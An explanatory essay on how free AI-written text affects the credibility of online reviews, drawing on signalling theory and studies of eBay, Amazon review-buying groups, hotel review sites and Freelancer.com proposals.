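# Online reviews when fake text is free and AI agents read it

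## What reviews tell a buyer and what it costs to fake one

Online reviews are ratings and comments that customers publish about products and sellers for later customers to read. They appear on marketplaces such as Amazon and eBay and on sites for restaurants, hotels and doctors, and most shoppers look at them before they buy. A reputation system collects reports of past dealings and shows them to later buyers. Some sellers have always tried to fake these reports. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now write a plausible review in seconds at almost no cost. AI systems also now read reviews on people's behalf. They summarize hundreds of comments, answer questions about which product to get, or, as shopping agents, compare products and place the order.

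### The buyer's problem

A shopper in a store can inspect a kettle before buying it. Online, she pays before she sees it, and the seller may be a stranger. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) describes what tends to follow. Sellers exaggerate, or get careless once they have the money. Buyers lower their offers to cover the risk, and unless something restores their confidence, poor sellers drive out good ones. The economist George Akerlof made this argument in 1970 about "lemons", used cars whose faults only the seller knows.

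Suppose a sound kettle is worth $40 to a buyer, a defective one is worth nothing, and both sell for $30. The buyer gains $10 on a sound kettle and loses $30 on a defective one, so buying makes sense only if the chance of getting a sound one is above 75%. The seller pays $20 for a sound kettle and $5 for a defective one, so he earns $10 or $25 a sale. If buyers can't find out what he sold before, he makes more money selling defective kettles. Buyers who understand this don't buy, even though the sale of a sound kettle would have left each side $10 better off.

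A reputation system helps buyers find the sellers and products that earlier customers were happy with. It also gives sellers a reason to be honest, because a bad report loses them later sales. If selling one defective kettle ends the seller's trade, cheating earns him $25 once, while honest dealing earns him $10 on every sale. He therefore makes more by being honest if he expects at least two more customers after this one.

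Those customers need not be repeat buyers, which matters a great deal online. *The Digitization of Word of Mouth* (Dellarocas, 2003) surveys eBay data in which 89% of buyer-seller pairs traded only once in five months. The seller stays honest because strangers will read about him. A seller who can buy praise therefore damages both jobs of reviews, since he misleads the next buyer and escapes punishment for cheating the last one.

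There is evidence that reviews make sellers behave better. In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings for buyers, so buyers could complain without fear of retaliation. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) studied how sellers responded to the more candid ratings. They found that sellers with poorer ratings improved but still trailed the others, and that most of the gain came from sellers behaving better. Economists still dispute how much of the benefit comes from better conduct and how much from bad sellers leaving or losing business.

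### Rating, count and text

A product page usually shows a buyer the average rating, the number of reviews, and the text of the reviews. The buyer learns something different from each, and some are easier to fake than others.

A seller's average rating is quick to read but tends to bunch near the top. In the eBay data Dellarocas surveys, 99.1% of buyers' comments were positive, so a high score alone does little to distinguish one seller from another.

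An average rating is more reliable when it is based on more reviews. One standard estimate assumes that every success rate is equally likely before any reviews come in, and puts the chance that the next sale goes well at (good reviews + 1) / (all reviews + 2). That gives 86% for a product with five good reviews out of five and 98% for one with 490 out of 500, so the second is the safer purchase despite its ten complaints. Resnick and colleagues report a related pattern in eBay sales from one day in February 1999. Among sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings, buyers left a neutral or negative rating on 0.71% of sales if the seller had no earlier neutral or negative ratings, and on 2.50% if the seller had one. The second figure is rough because it comes from only 7 of 280 sales. Among sellers with 500 or more positive ratings, one earlier neutral or negative rating made no detectable difference.

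Of the average rating, the review count and the review text, only the text explains why reviewers liked or disliked a product. A buyer can learn from it that a kettle is slow or that its lid sticks, and decide whether she minds. The text is also the only one of the three that a language model can produce unaided, because somebody has to post from an account to change the average or the count.

### What a good record is worth

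Sellers with good ratings often charge more, but they may also write better listings or stock better goods. To isolate the effect of ratings, Resnick and colleagues ran an experiment on eBay. One of them, John Swanson, was an established dealer in vintage postcards with a net score above 2,000 (positive ratings minus negative ones) and only one negative rating. He put together 200 matched pairs of postcard lots and set up seven new seller identities with no history. For each pair, he chose at random which lot to sell under his own name and sold the other under a new identity. He listed the two lots two weeks apart on the same terms and gave every buyer the same service.

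A pricing error ruled out two pairs, leaving 198. Swanson's established identity sold 63% of its lots and the new ones sold 56%. Buyers were willing to pay the established identity 8.1% more, or roughly $1.20 on a lot at the median price of $14.99. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about −1% to nearly 19%, though it is significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.044). Previous customers may also account for part of the premium. People who had left Swanson feedback before the experiment made up 24% of the bidder-lot combinations under his own name and 11% under the new names, and some of them may have relied on memory rather than the public score.

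In a smaller follow-up with 35 pairs, one or two negative comments on a new seller's record had no measurable effect. Resnick and colleagues suspect that most bidders looked at the net score beside the listing and never opened the comments.

Reputation can keep sellers honest only if buyers pay a premium like this, because a good record must earn back at least what it costs to build. The premium also gives sellers a reason to fake a good record. At $1.20 a sale, a seller with 1,000 sales a year takes in $1,200 more for the same goods. Postcard sales from two decades ago are a poor guide to how much a faker can gain today, when ratings also influence where a product appears in search results.

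### Costly signals and cheap talk

Economists have two standard explanations for why a buyer should believe online reviews, and the dispute over AI-written reviews is largely about which one fits.

A costly signal is a message that is informative because it costs honest senders less than dishonest ones. The idea comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), where the signal is education. Suppose weaker workers are worth 1 to an employer and stronger workers 2, and y units of schooling cost a weaker worker y and a stronger worker y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of schooling and 1 to everyone else. Weaker workers don't get the schooling if 2 − y* is less than 1, and stronger workers do if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1, so any y* between 1 and 2 separates the two groups. If schooling cost everyone the same, both groups would make the same choice and the employer would learn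 nothing from it.

Cheap talk is a message that costs nothing to send. It informs the reader only to the extent that sender and reader share interests, or that some senders are honest. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) give the example of a job applicant who would hate a job beyond her ability. She will describe her ability truthfully, and the employer can believe her. If she wants the better-paid job whatever her ability, the employer learns nothing from her claim. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, show that between these extremes the sender can still inform the reader, but less precisely as their interests diverge. In an example from Wolitzky (2024), *Cheap Talk*, quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A sender who wants the reader to overrate it by 0.1 can credibly report only whether it is above or below 0.3. If he wants it overrated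 by 0.25 or more, nothing he says is credible.

A past customer usually has no stake in what the next one buys, so her review is useful even though it takes little effort to write. A seller posing as a customer wants the sale whatever the product's quality, just as job applicants want the better-paid job whatever their ability. Both write the same kind of text, so a buyer can rely on reviews only if enough of the reviewers are honest, or if posting is harder or more expensive for an impostor than for a real customer.

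### Four costs of a fake review

A review is fake if it does not report a genuine experience or hides that someone paid for it. The cost of faking one has four parts.

- Writing: the time of whoever composes the text.
- An account: one that the site accepts and readers find believable. One party may run many accounts and present them as separate people; computer scientists call these Sybil identities.
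- A purchase: many sites accept reviews only from buyers, or mark a "verified purchase" when the reviewer's account bought the product. The mark does not show that the review is honest.
- The risk of removal or penalty: the platform may delete the review or suspend the seller, and regulators may act too. The UK government announced a ban on fake reviews in 2024.

The cost of one fake review is w + a + p + qL, where w, a and p are the costs of writing, account and purchase, q is the chance of getting caught, and L is what the seller then loses. Language models bring w close to zero, but how much that matters depends on the size of the other terms. The figures in this example are invented, with writing at $3 per review. On a marketplace where the account costs $2, the purchase costs $12 (the seller gets his own price back, but loses the item and the platform's fee) and the expected penalty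 is $10, free writing cuts the total from $27 to $24. On an open review site that requires no purchase, where the account and the expected penalty are 50 cents each, it cuts the total from $4 to $1.

The postcard researchers faced these costs when their follow-up required negative comments on some of the new sellers. eBay accepted feedback only from people who had completed an auction, so they had to buy the lots. The comments were easy to write, such as a line about an item not matching its description, but the accounts were less convincing because all of them had zero feedback. Two complaints against one seller also went up within a minute of each other, which the researchers later called an error that might have made bidders suspicious. Account history, purchase and timing are all part of a review's provenance, meaning what is known of its origin apart from its words.

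An honest reviewer already has the account and the product, risks no penalty, and spends only the time it takes to write. In Spence's terms, most of what separates honest from dishonest senders is the account, the purchase and the risk, and a language model removes none of these. The text may also have helped separate them, because someone who has used the kettle for a month can describe it in detail more easily than someone who has never seen it. Free writing threatens that advantage most. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) concludes that review systems are now open to mechanised fraud unless they can rely on trustworthy purchase verification. Sellers can fake purchases too, but doing so costs money. *Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2024) tracked about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers bought reviews through private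 Facebook groups.

### Fake is not the same as synthetic

Synthetic text is text that a language model wrote, whether true or false. Meng and colleagues cite a 2023 definition from the UK's Department for Business and Trade, under which a review is fake if it reflects no genuine experience and aims to mislead, whether a paid person or an AI system wrote it. A review that a language model wrote about a buyer's genuine experience is therefore synthetic but not fake, though people often use "AI-generated" and "fake" interchangeably. By the 2023 definition, the department judged that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party e-commerce platforms were probably fake, most of them positive.

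| | Genuine experience, no hidden payment | No genuine experience, or hidden payment |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote the text | Honest review: a customer describes the kettle she uses | Fake review: a recruit praises a kettle in return for a secret refund |
| A language model wrote some or all of the text | AI-assisted review: a customer gives a chatbot her notes and posts the result | Fake review in synthetic text: a seller prompts for fifty happy customers |

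A buyer cares whether a review is misleading, but software that recognises machine-written text can at best identify how the review was written. A site that deleted all machine-written reviews would remove an honest one from a customer who used a chatbot because she writes poorly in English, and keep one that a recruit typed by hand in return for a hidden refund. The recruit's review is misleading even if he tried the kettle and liked it, because readers can't allow for a motive they don't know about.

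### Two questions and three views

This raises the questions of whether reviews can still inform buyers once convincing text is free, and how an AI system that reads reviews for someone should weigh them when any of them may be synthetic. There are three main views on the first question.

1. Free writing empties reviews of information, because readers can no longer tell a customer's words from a seller's.
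2. Accounts and purchases are the real barrier, so reviews survive wherever platforms keep those expensive to fake.
3. Buyers and prices adjust, so that people discount ratings they distrust, sellers change what they charge, and reviews stay useful in spite of some manipulation.

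## The view that free writing empties reviews of information

The most pessimistic view of online reviews holds that detailed reviews used to be believable because they were harder to fake than to write honestly. A real customer could simply describe a kettle, while a hired writer who had never seen it had to study the listing, read reviews of similar kettles and invent consistent details. A language model removes that extra effort, because a seller can prompt it for details like sticky lids and short cords. On this view, bad kettles then get the same kind of reviews as good ones, and buyers learn nothing from reading them.

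### The separating condition

Spence's argument about schooling carries over to reviews with one change. His strong and weak workers want the same pay rise, while a customer and a cheating seller get different things out of a review. Let v be what the customer gains from posting a detailed review, such as the satisfaction of helping other shoppers, and c what it costs her to write. Let V be the extra profit a seller makes from one convincing fake, and C the cost of writing it. Detailed reviews separate honest senders from dishonest ones when

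c < v and C > V.

The first inequality means that customers bother to write, and the second that sellers don't find it worth their while to fake.

Suppose a detailed review takes a customer five minutes, which she values at $1, and gives her $2 worth of satisfaction. A hired writer needs forty minutes to fake one and charges $8, but the fake would earn the seller only $5. If we ignore the account, the purchase and the risk of getting caught, the customer will write her review and the seller won't buy the fake, so a buyer can trust the detail. Short praise such as "great kettle, fast delivery" costs either of them a few cents, so buyers should have been ignoring it even before writing became free.

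If a language model will write a review for anyone for a cent, the customer still posts, but so does the seller, to whom a review is worth $5. Longer reviews are no more credible, because extra length is free too. A posting fee doesn't help, because it would have to exceed $5 to deter the seller, and the customer gives up at $2. Sellers often want a review posted more than customers do, so reviews can distinguish the two only if a fake review costs more than an honest one.

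The effect on reviews therefore depends on whether AI closes the gap in costs or just lowers both. *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024) draws this distinction for signals of mental effort in general. A signal collapses if AI lets people who found it hard to produce do so as easily as people who found it easy, but it keeps some of its force if AI halves the costs for both groups. In the kettle example, halving brings the costs to 50 cents and $4, so faking pays. A review with twice the detail would again cost $1 and $8, and would separate customers from impostors as before. The pessimistic view holds only if AI cuts the impostor's costs by a larger proportion than the customer's.

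Even a small number of fakes can do buyers a lot of harm. A $30 kettle is worth buying only if the chance that it is sound exceeds 75%. Suppose half of all kettles are sound, and detailed praise makes up 60% of a sound kettle's reviews and 10% of a defective one's, from owners who haven't hit the fault yet. A buyer who opens one review at random and finds detailed praise can put the chance that the kettle is sound at 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or 86%, so she buys it. If the typical defective kettle has ten genuine reviews and its seller adds five fakes, detailed praise makes up six of its 15 reviews, or 40%. The same review now implies a chance of only 60%, so she doesn't buy, and the sellers of sound kettles lose a sale.

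### Job applications on Freelancer.com

The best evidence that free writing can empty text of information comes from freelance work. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied Freelancer.com, a site where employers post small jobs and workers apply with a price and a short written proposal. Their data cover about 61,000 fixed-price coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, with 2.7 million applications. They had a language model score proposals from 0 to 18, mostly on how closely each one addressed the particular job, and used click records to measure how long workers spent on each proposal.

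Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of getting the job as much as cutting the price by about $26, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Workers who spent longer on a proposal scored higher and were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. In the later data, the same improvement in score was worth about $15. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those that took longer scored lower. Scores varied more than before, so employers could still tell proposals apart, but a high score no longer predicted a good result.

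Those results are observed, but the headline result, on who gets the work, comes from a simulation. Galdin and Silbert built a model in which each worker privately knows his ability and what the job would cost him, then picks a price and how much effort to put into tailoring his proposal. Effort e costs a worker of ability a the amount e² / (2·exp(a)), so the same effort costs an abler worker less. Employers see the price, the proposal and the worker's profile, but can't see ability directly, and they hire whoever looks like the best value. Galdin and Silbert used data from before ChatGPT to estimate how the chance of winning a job varied with price and effort, then worked out what ability and cost would have made each worker's choice the best one for him.

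They then simulated the market without proposals, so that workers competed on price and profile alone. Employers hire workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those from the bottom fifth 14% more often, and average wages fall by 5%. Employers are about as well off as before, because they pay less for weaker workers. Abler workers are hired less often partly because they tend to have higher costs, which puts them at a disadvantage when price matters more.

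The model's assumptions nearly guarantee the direction of these effects, as Galdin and Silbert acknowledge. Ability in the model is whatever makes a tailored proposal easy to write, and a worker's profile explains only about 3% of the variation in ability, so removing the proposal was bound to hurt able workers. The paper's contribution is its estimate of how large the effects are. That estimate describes an extreme case, since employers still gave some weight to proposals in 2024.

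Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, looked at what actually happened on the same site when it introduced its writing tool in April 2023. Using 5.8 million applications from January to September of that year, they measured how many of a job post's distinctive words appeared in the cover letter. The link between a well-matched letter and a callback from the employer weakened by 52% overall, by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters written without it. Employers couldn't see who had used the tool, so workers who tailored their own letters also got less credit for it. A customer who writes a careful review by hand may have the same problem.

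They found no change in overall hiring or wages, though they call this result preliminary. It doesn't settle whether the simulation is right, because the simulated effect is mainly on which workers get jobs, and averages can hide that.

### Writing with and without experience

Product reviews are closer in one respect to the experiments in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* by Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026). In 2023 they asked 343 people to pitch themselves for a job or pitch a business idea, once in a field they had experience in and once in a field they didn't. Each person therefore wrote both from knowledge, much as a customer does, and from guesswork, much as a hired reviewer does. They wrote without ChatGPT first and could then use it to revise. Another 801 people with hiring or investing experience read the pitches, were told which ones had been written with ChatGPT's help, and estimated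 how likely it was that the writer knew the field.

With ChatGPT, the readers' errors rose by 4% to 9%, depending on the measure. On the simplest measure, squared error without logarithms, the increase was too small to detect. The pitches got slightly higher ratings, and the ratings varied less. Readers were willing to pay about $2 more per pitch, on a base of $37, for a costlier check such as a background investigation. Experienced writers still scored higher than inexperienced ones, by 0.13 points on a five-point scale with ChatGPT, compared with 0.18 without it.

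That effect is much smaller than a collapse. The participants were online recruits with little at stake, and the ChatGPT of 2023 was far weaker than current models, which can probably give an inexperienced writer more useful information. *Labor market signals* (2026), a study of cover letters, likewise found that language models help weaker applicants most and make letters less informative.

Cowgill and colleagues also show when AI should make readers more accurate. In their model, the quality of a pitch is the sum of effort, expertise, a boost from AI and noise. Readers become more accurate if AI boosts experts much more than non-experts, and less accurate if it boosts both about equally or non-experts somewhat more. Overall, ChatGPT seemed to help non-experts slightly more, though the evidence for this was weak (p = 0.072). Among writers from non-English-speaking countries, it helped experts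 more, and readers judged those writers more accurately by one of two measures. A likely reason is that experts know their trade's English terms and can steer the model, while newcomers with limited English can't.

For reviews, the equivalent question is whether a language model gives more help to a customer with something to report or to a seller faking a review. A customer who has a lot to say about her kettle but writes poor English could gain more than the seller. But the seller can paste in his competitors' reviews and ask the model for the kinds of detail that buyers respond to.

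### When honest senders have to do more

AI can also do harm even when honest and dishonest messages still look different. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models high- and low-ability senders who write an application, with or without paid AI help. They can also supply evidence that AI can't easily replace, such as a supervised work trial. AI saves low-ability senders more effort than high-ability ones, though low-ability senders still spend more time editing its output. High-ability senders who want to stand out then have to produce more.

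The numbers in this example are invented but fit the model's conditions. Being recognised as able is worth 4. A unit of writing quality costs an able sender 2 and a less able one 4, so one unit is enough to deter imitators, and able senders spend 2 to prove their ability. With AI, including the price of using it, a unit costs an able sender 0.75 and a less able one 1.25. Less able senders now gain from imitating until quality reaches 3.2 units, so able senders must spend 0.75 × 3.2, or 2.4. Employers can still tell who is able, but able senders spend more than before AI, even though each unit is cheaper.

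Vaccari finds that if recognition isn't worth the extra effort, everyone can end up sending the same application and getting the same assessment. That is less likely if senders can supply enough hard-to-fake evidence. The outcome also depends on what AI companies charge. When several companies sell the same tool at cost, able senders in his model distinguish themselves because they need less editing than the others. Customers writing reviews may not have that advantage over a seller who reviews a product he has never used.

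An applicant may put up with the extra effort because it could lead to a job, but a reviewer has much less reason to. If buyers come to trust only reviews with three times the detail, or with a video, the customer in the first example would have to spend time worth $3 to get $2 of satisfaction, so she won't write a review.

### How far a review resembles an application

The loss of effort as a signal does less harm to reviews than to job applications, provided that most reviewers are honest. An employer reads a cover letter to learn about the person who wrote it, and the effort put into it shows that the applicant read the job post and cares about the work. A buyer reads a review to learn about the product, so a report that a kettle leaks is valuable to her even if the reviewer was lazy.

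Most customers, unlike applicants, also have no stake in the reader's choice. Galdin and Silbert similarly say in their conclusion that making writing easier can disrupt a market where people write to persuade, but may improve one where they write to inform. Reviews include both kinds of writing, since some reviewers are sellers posing as customers.

A recommendation letter falls between an application and a review, since it is testimony about someone else. Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024), in *Generative AI as Economic Agents*, use one to show how a technology that saves effort can leave people worse off. A professor writes for a student who is equally likely to be strong or typical, and a strong letter takes effort. The employer gains 1 from hiring a strong student and loses 2 from hiring a typical one. If strong letters become so easy to write that every student gets one, the employer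 expects to lose 0.5 per hire and stops hiring, which hurts the strong students. The professor, though, wants even the typical student to get the job, which makes him more like a seller than a past customer.

Another, simpler objection is that short reviews never took much effort to write. A person could fake a line of praise in under a minute, so a technology that saves that minute shouldn't change much. This is right about one-line praise and star ratings but less convincing for detailed text, because even a little effort can be informative. Before ChatGPT, workers on Freelancer.com spent an average of about a minute and a half on each application, including reading time, and employers still learned something useful from the applications.

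Defenders of the pessimistic view can reply that the effort of writing a single review was never the main obstacle. A seller who wants fifty fake reviews needs them to sound like fifty different people, and one person writing them all tends to repeat himself. When Galdin and Silbert scored proposals for tailoring, they gave no credit to near-copies of another proposal by the same worker, a check that catches lazy reuse. A language model can write fifty distinct reviews in ten languages, some with minor complaints to make the praise believable. In experiments, readers mostly fail to spot synthetic reviews. The volume of writing can also overwhelm readers. Jobs in the Freelancer.com sample drew 29 applications on average before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards, though AI may not account for all of the increase.

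This reply is strongest where writing was most of the cost of a fake review. In the earlier cost example, free writing cuts the cost of a fake on the open review site to $1, so a fake worth $2.50 to the seller becomes profitable there. The same fake still loses money on the marketplace that requires a purchase, even if it is written in many languages.

Evidence from Freelancer.com also counts against the view in its general form. Cui and colleagues found that as employers there gave less weight to cover letters, the link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score grew 22% stronger. The site calculates that score from the number and strength of the worker's past reviews. Once writing took little effort, these employers relied more on reviews, which workers normally can't get until they have won and completed a job.

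## The view that accounts and purchases are the barrier, not words

Like the employers on Freelancer.com, people who hold the second view of online reviews trust signals that take more than words to produce. They argue that the text was always a small obstacle to faking a review compared with the account, the purchase and the risk of getting caught. If they are right, AI should do little harm to reviews on sites that require a purchase and much more on sites where anyone can post.

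### How a seller buys a review

He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, studied the private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruit reviewers. Between March and October 2020 they found about 23 such groups on a typical day, with an average of 16,000 members each, though some people belonged to several. Sellers posted 568 requests per group per day. Facebook deleted groups from time to time, and new ones soon appeared.

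A typical deal went like this:

1. The seller posted a picture of the product in a group with a phrase such as "need reviews". Anyone could find the groups by searching Facebook for "Amazon Review".
2. An interested member and the seller exchanged private messages. Sellers accepted only people in the United States whose Amazon accounts already had a history of reviews.
3. The seller sent search terms instead of a link, to avoid alerting Amazon. The recruit found the product by searching, and bought it at the listed price.
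4. The recruit waited about ten days, if the seller's instructions were followed, and posted a five-star review. Sellers encouraged long, detailed reviews with photos or video. In many cases the recruit had not used the product or even opened it.
5. The seller then refunded the price through PayPal, usually with the sales tax and PayPal's fee on top. For about 15% of products the seller also paid a cash commission, which averaged $6.24 and never exceeded $15.

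Amazon has at times allowed sellers to give away products in return for reviews, but those reviewers could post any rating and normally disclosed the gift. Reviewers recruited on Facebook got their money back only if they gave five stars, and readers had no way of knowing about the deal.

### What sellers got for their money

From October 2019 to June 2020, research assistants picked requests from the groups more or less at random and identified about 1,500 products on Amazon. Few of them were new or badly rated. The median product had been on sale for five months, cost $24 and had 45 reviews. The average rating was 4.4 stars, compared with 4.2 for products in the same search results, although earlier fake reviews may have contributed to the difference. Almost none of the sellers were well-known brands.

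Once a seller started recruiting, the number of new reviews per week roughly doubled. The average rating of those reviews rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, then fell back within two to four weeks. Sales rose from about 16 to about 20 units a week. But many sellers cut their prices and bought more advertising at the same time, so the reviews may not have caused all of the increase in sales.

To isolate the effect of the reviews, He and colleagues studied a period in mid-March 2020 when Amazon deleted far more reviews than usual. Sellers of 74 products had begun recruiting reviewers around then and saw almost no increase in reviews. The researchers compared these products with 1,307 others whose sellers had recruited at different times. Amazon ranks products by sales, with 1 as the best seller. The 74 products' rank number rose by about 22%, meaning that they sold less, while that of the others fell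 by about 16%. When the researchers reran the analysis as if the purge had happened four weeks earlier or later, the gap disappeared. The result still calls for caution because the purge coincided with the start of the pandemic in the United States, when demand for some products swung sharply. The method corrects for swings that affected all products equally, but not for those that affected only some.

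After sellers stopped recruiting reviewers, sales fell and new reviews averaged about 0.16 stars lower than during the campaign. Among products that had been on sale for less than 60 days when recruiting began, more than a fifth of the new ratings posted two months after it ended were one star. The angry reviews often mentioned wasted money and products that had stopped working. Many of these sellers were evidently using fake reviews to sell poor products, though one-star ratings are only a rough guide to what buyers lost.

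### The cost of one fake review

He and colleagues also worked out what a fake review costs the seller. He refunds the recruit the price of the product, but Amazon has already passed that price on to him, less its fee. What he really loses is the product itself, the fees, the tax and any cash commission:

cost = m + P(t + f + c) + k

Here m is what the product costs to make and P is its price. The sales tax rate t is 6.56%, PayPal's fee f is 2.9%, and Amazon's fee c is 8% or 15% in most categories. The cash commission is k.

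Their example is a product that sells for $25 and costs $15 to make. The table uses the 8% fee. It also counts the whole average commission of $6.24 as payment for writing, which overstates the price of the text because the commission also pays the recruit for lending an account and taking a risk.

| Cost to the seller | Writing paid | Writing free |
|---|---|---|
| Making the product that the recruit keeps | $15.00 | $15.00 |
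| Sales tax | $1.64 | $1.64 |
| PayPal's fee | $0.73 | $0.73 |
| Amazon's fee | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Cash for the recruit | $6.24 | $0.00 |
| Total | $25.61 | $19.37 |

Free text therefore cuts the cost of a fake review by about a quarter at most. Each extra sale to a real customer earns the seller $8 after Amazon's fee, so a fake review pays for itself after 2.4 extra sales instead of 3.2.

Most sellers can't make even this saving, because about 85% of products came with no cash commission and recruits wrote the review in exchange for the free product. AI would help these sellers only if recruits accepted a smaller refund for less work. If writing the review took $3 worth of a recruit's time and the seller could withhold that much of the refund, the cost would fall from $19.37 to about $16.30.

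These sellers already had convincing text. Hollenbeck explained in Nautilus' *How can we spot fake product reviews?* that paid reviewers have a strong financial incentive to get past Amazon's filter, so they write reviews that seem authentic. Language models can do this too, but they replace people who were already good at it.

### Sites where anyone can post

The calculation is different on an open site. *Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) mentions that people on Fiverr, a marketplace for small freelance jobs, offered to write positive or negative hotel reviews for $5. Suppose this price included the use of an account worth 50 cents, and the risk of a penalty cost the hotel another 50 cents, as in the invented open site described earlier. Free writing would then cut the cost of a fake by more than 80%, from $5.50 to $1. A fake that earned the hotel $3 would go from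 losing $2.50 to making $2.

Their study shows how much difference it made, before language models, to let anyone post a review. In October 2011 they collected reviews of 2,931 hotels in American cities from TripAdvisor and Expedia. Anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked at least one night at the hotel through Expedia in the previous six months. Expedia reviewers therefore had to pay by card and identify themselves to the site.

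Mayzlin and colleagues asked whether the gap between a hotel's reviews on TripAdvisor and Expedia was different for hotels with a stronger motive to cheat. A direct comparison of the sites wouldn't have been enough, because they may attract different travellers. TripAdvisor's reviewers were harsher overall, with an average of 3.52 stars per hotel against 3.95 on Expedia. Someone who owns a single hotel keeps all the profit from a fake review and risks only that hotel's name. A company with 41 hotels would gain no more from one fake and would put all 41 at risk. After it emerged that an executive at the Clare Inn in Ireland had solicited positive reviews, TripAdvisor put a warning on the hotel's page and removed reviews from other hotels in the same group.

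The results fit this account of motives. The average hotel had 120 TripAdvisor reviews, 37 of them five-star. Mayzlin and colleagues estimate that an independent hotel with a small owner had about seven more fake positive reviews than a chain hotel with a large owner. They also estimate that a hotel within half a kilometre of such an independent had about six more fake negative reviews than an isolated hotel, presumably because the neighbour posted them.

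The second estimate is more convincing. TripAdvisor's users may just like independent hotels more than Expedia's users do, which would produce extra five-star reviews without any cheating. They seem much less likely to dislike a hotel because of who owns the one next door, since most guests don't know that. Both figures are differences between types of hotel, so they leave out any faking that all hotels did equally.

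A fake review already cost only $5, far less than a night in a hotel, yet large hotel owners seem to have held back. Mayzlin and colleagues think the main deterrent for a hotel was the risk of public exposure. If so, free fake text changes little for a big chain, even on an open site. It matters most for sellers who have no reputation to lose, or who can hide behind someone else's account.

Restaurants show a similar pattern. Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It till you make it*, studied the incentives for fraud on Yelp, where reviewers don't have to prove they ate at the restaurant. They used the reviews that Yelp's software filtered out as a stand-in for fakes. Filtered reviews were more common for restaurants with low ratings, for independent restaurants and for those with more competitors nearby. If the software was quicker to suspect reviews of small restaurants, that would explain some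 of the pattern. But the hotel study, which didn't rely on a filter, also found more signs of faking among independents.

The two kinds of site also seem to attract different text. Luca and Zervas found that Yelp was less likely to filter out longer reviews. On Amazon, the reviews that the platform later deleted were about a fifth longer than the ones it kept and had nearly twice as many photos. A seller who gives away a $15 product for a review has good reason to ask for a long one. This gives some support to the view that such sellers were never limited by a lack of text.

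Requiring a purchase excludes some honest reviewers. A guest who booked directly with a hotel couldn't review her stay on Expedia. The hotels in the study had nearly three times as many reviews on TripAdvisor as on Expedia, though the difference partly reflects how many people use each site.

### The limits of a verified purchase

One objection to this view is that the reviewers recruited on Facebook did buy the products, so their reviews were correctly marked as verified purchases. Among the products that He and colleagues tracked, 98% of the reviews that Amazon eventually deleted carried the mark, as did 96% of those it left up, so a shopper who read only verified reviews would have filtered out almost none of them.

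A purchase requirement can still work by making fakes too expensive, and it probably does prevent fake negative reviews of competitors. To plant one on a competitor's $25 product, a seller has to reimburse a recruit about $27, including tax and fees, and the competitor still gets paid for the sale. Any customers the competitor loses may go to a dozen other sellers. He et al. conclude that fake negative reviews are unlikely on Amazon for this reason, whereas the hotel and restaurant studies both found signs of them on sites where anyone can post.

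Fake praise is different because the seller gets most of the purchase price back. Each recruit's order also counts as a sale, and higher sales and more reviews move the product up in Amazon's search results. The tracked products kept their better search positions for at least two months after the recruiting stopped. So part of what the seller spends on a fake review pays for promotion.

Fake reviews also cost sellers of better products more. He and colleagues compare the $25 product that costs $15 to make with a better one that sells for the same price but costs $20. A fake review of the better product needs 8.1 extra sales to pay for itself, compared with 2.4 for the worse one, because the seller gives away something more valuable and earns less on each sale. This is the reverse of Spence's model, in which schooling costs more able workers less. If Amazon charges 8% on the $30 kettles from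 the beginning, the seller of defective ones pays about $10 for a fake review and makes more than $22 on each extra sale, so one extra sale covers two fake reviews.

In 2020, then, fake reviews still got onto Amazon because thousands of sellers were willing to pay the price that the purchase requirement set. The second view could still be right if it is narrowed to the claim that language models don't lower that price much. Reviews on a site that requires purchases would then be about as reliable as they were before ChatGPT.

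Even the narrower claim depends on sellers still needing recruits. The largest item in the table is the $15 product, which the seller loses because the recruit keeps it. If he controlled the buying account himself, he could order his own product, post an empty parcel and keep the item in stock. He would pay no PayPal fee, so the $25 product would cost him $3.64 in tax and Amazon's fee, plus postage and whatever the account costs. Recruits used to provide both believable accounts and fifty different writing styles. A language model now provides the styles, so the need for accounts keeps the price near $19.

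### The market in 2026

Sellers were still recruiting people to post reviews four years after ChatGPT came out. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes businesses openly offering free products or commissions for five-star reviews, often through Facebook. Specialised websites run similar operations, coordinating either individuals or bots. Professional practices in Canada have also reportedly bought Google reviews to promote themselves. Osborne finds that brokers have kept pace with better detection by finding more sophisticated ways to evade it.

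Sellers can now get the text for free, so if they still give away products, they are presumably paying for the accounts and the purchases, which fits the second view well. The bots fit it less well, since an operator who can run convincing accounts automatically doesn't have to give anything away. The recruits may also be using chatbots to write their reviews, which would let each of them take on more deals.

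Platforms have made less use of penalties than of other ways to raise the cost of a fake review. He and colleagues found that Amazon deleted about 43% of the reviews on the products they tracked, and appeared to choose its targets well. But deletion took more than 100 days on average, with a median of 53, while half of the recruiting campaigns lasted six days or less. By then, the sellers had made their extra sales. The researchers saw few signs that Amazon removed the products, banned the sellers or moved the products down in search results. They suggest that making a product less visible when its fake reviews are deleted could make this profitable practice very unprofitable.

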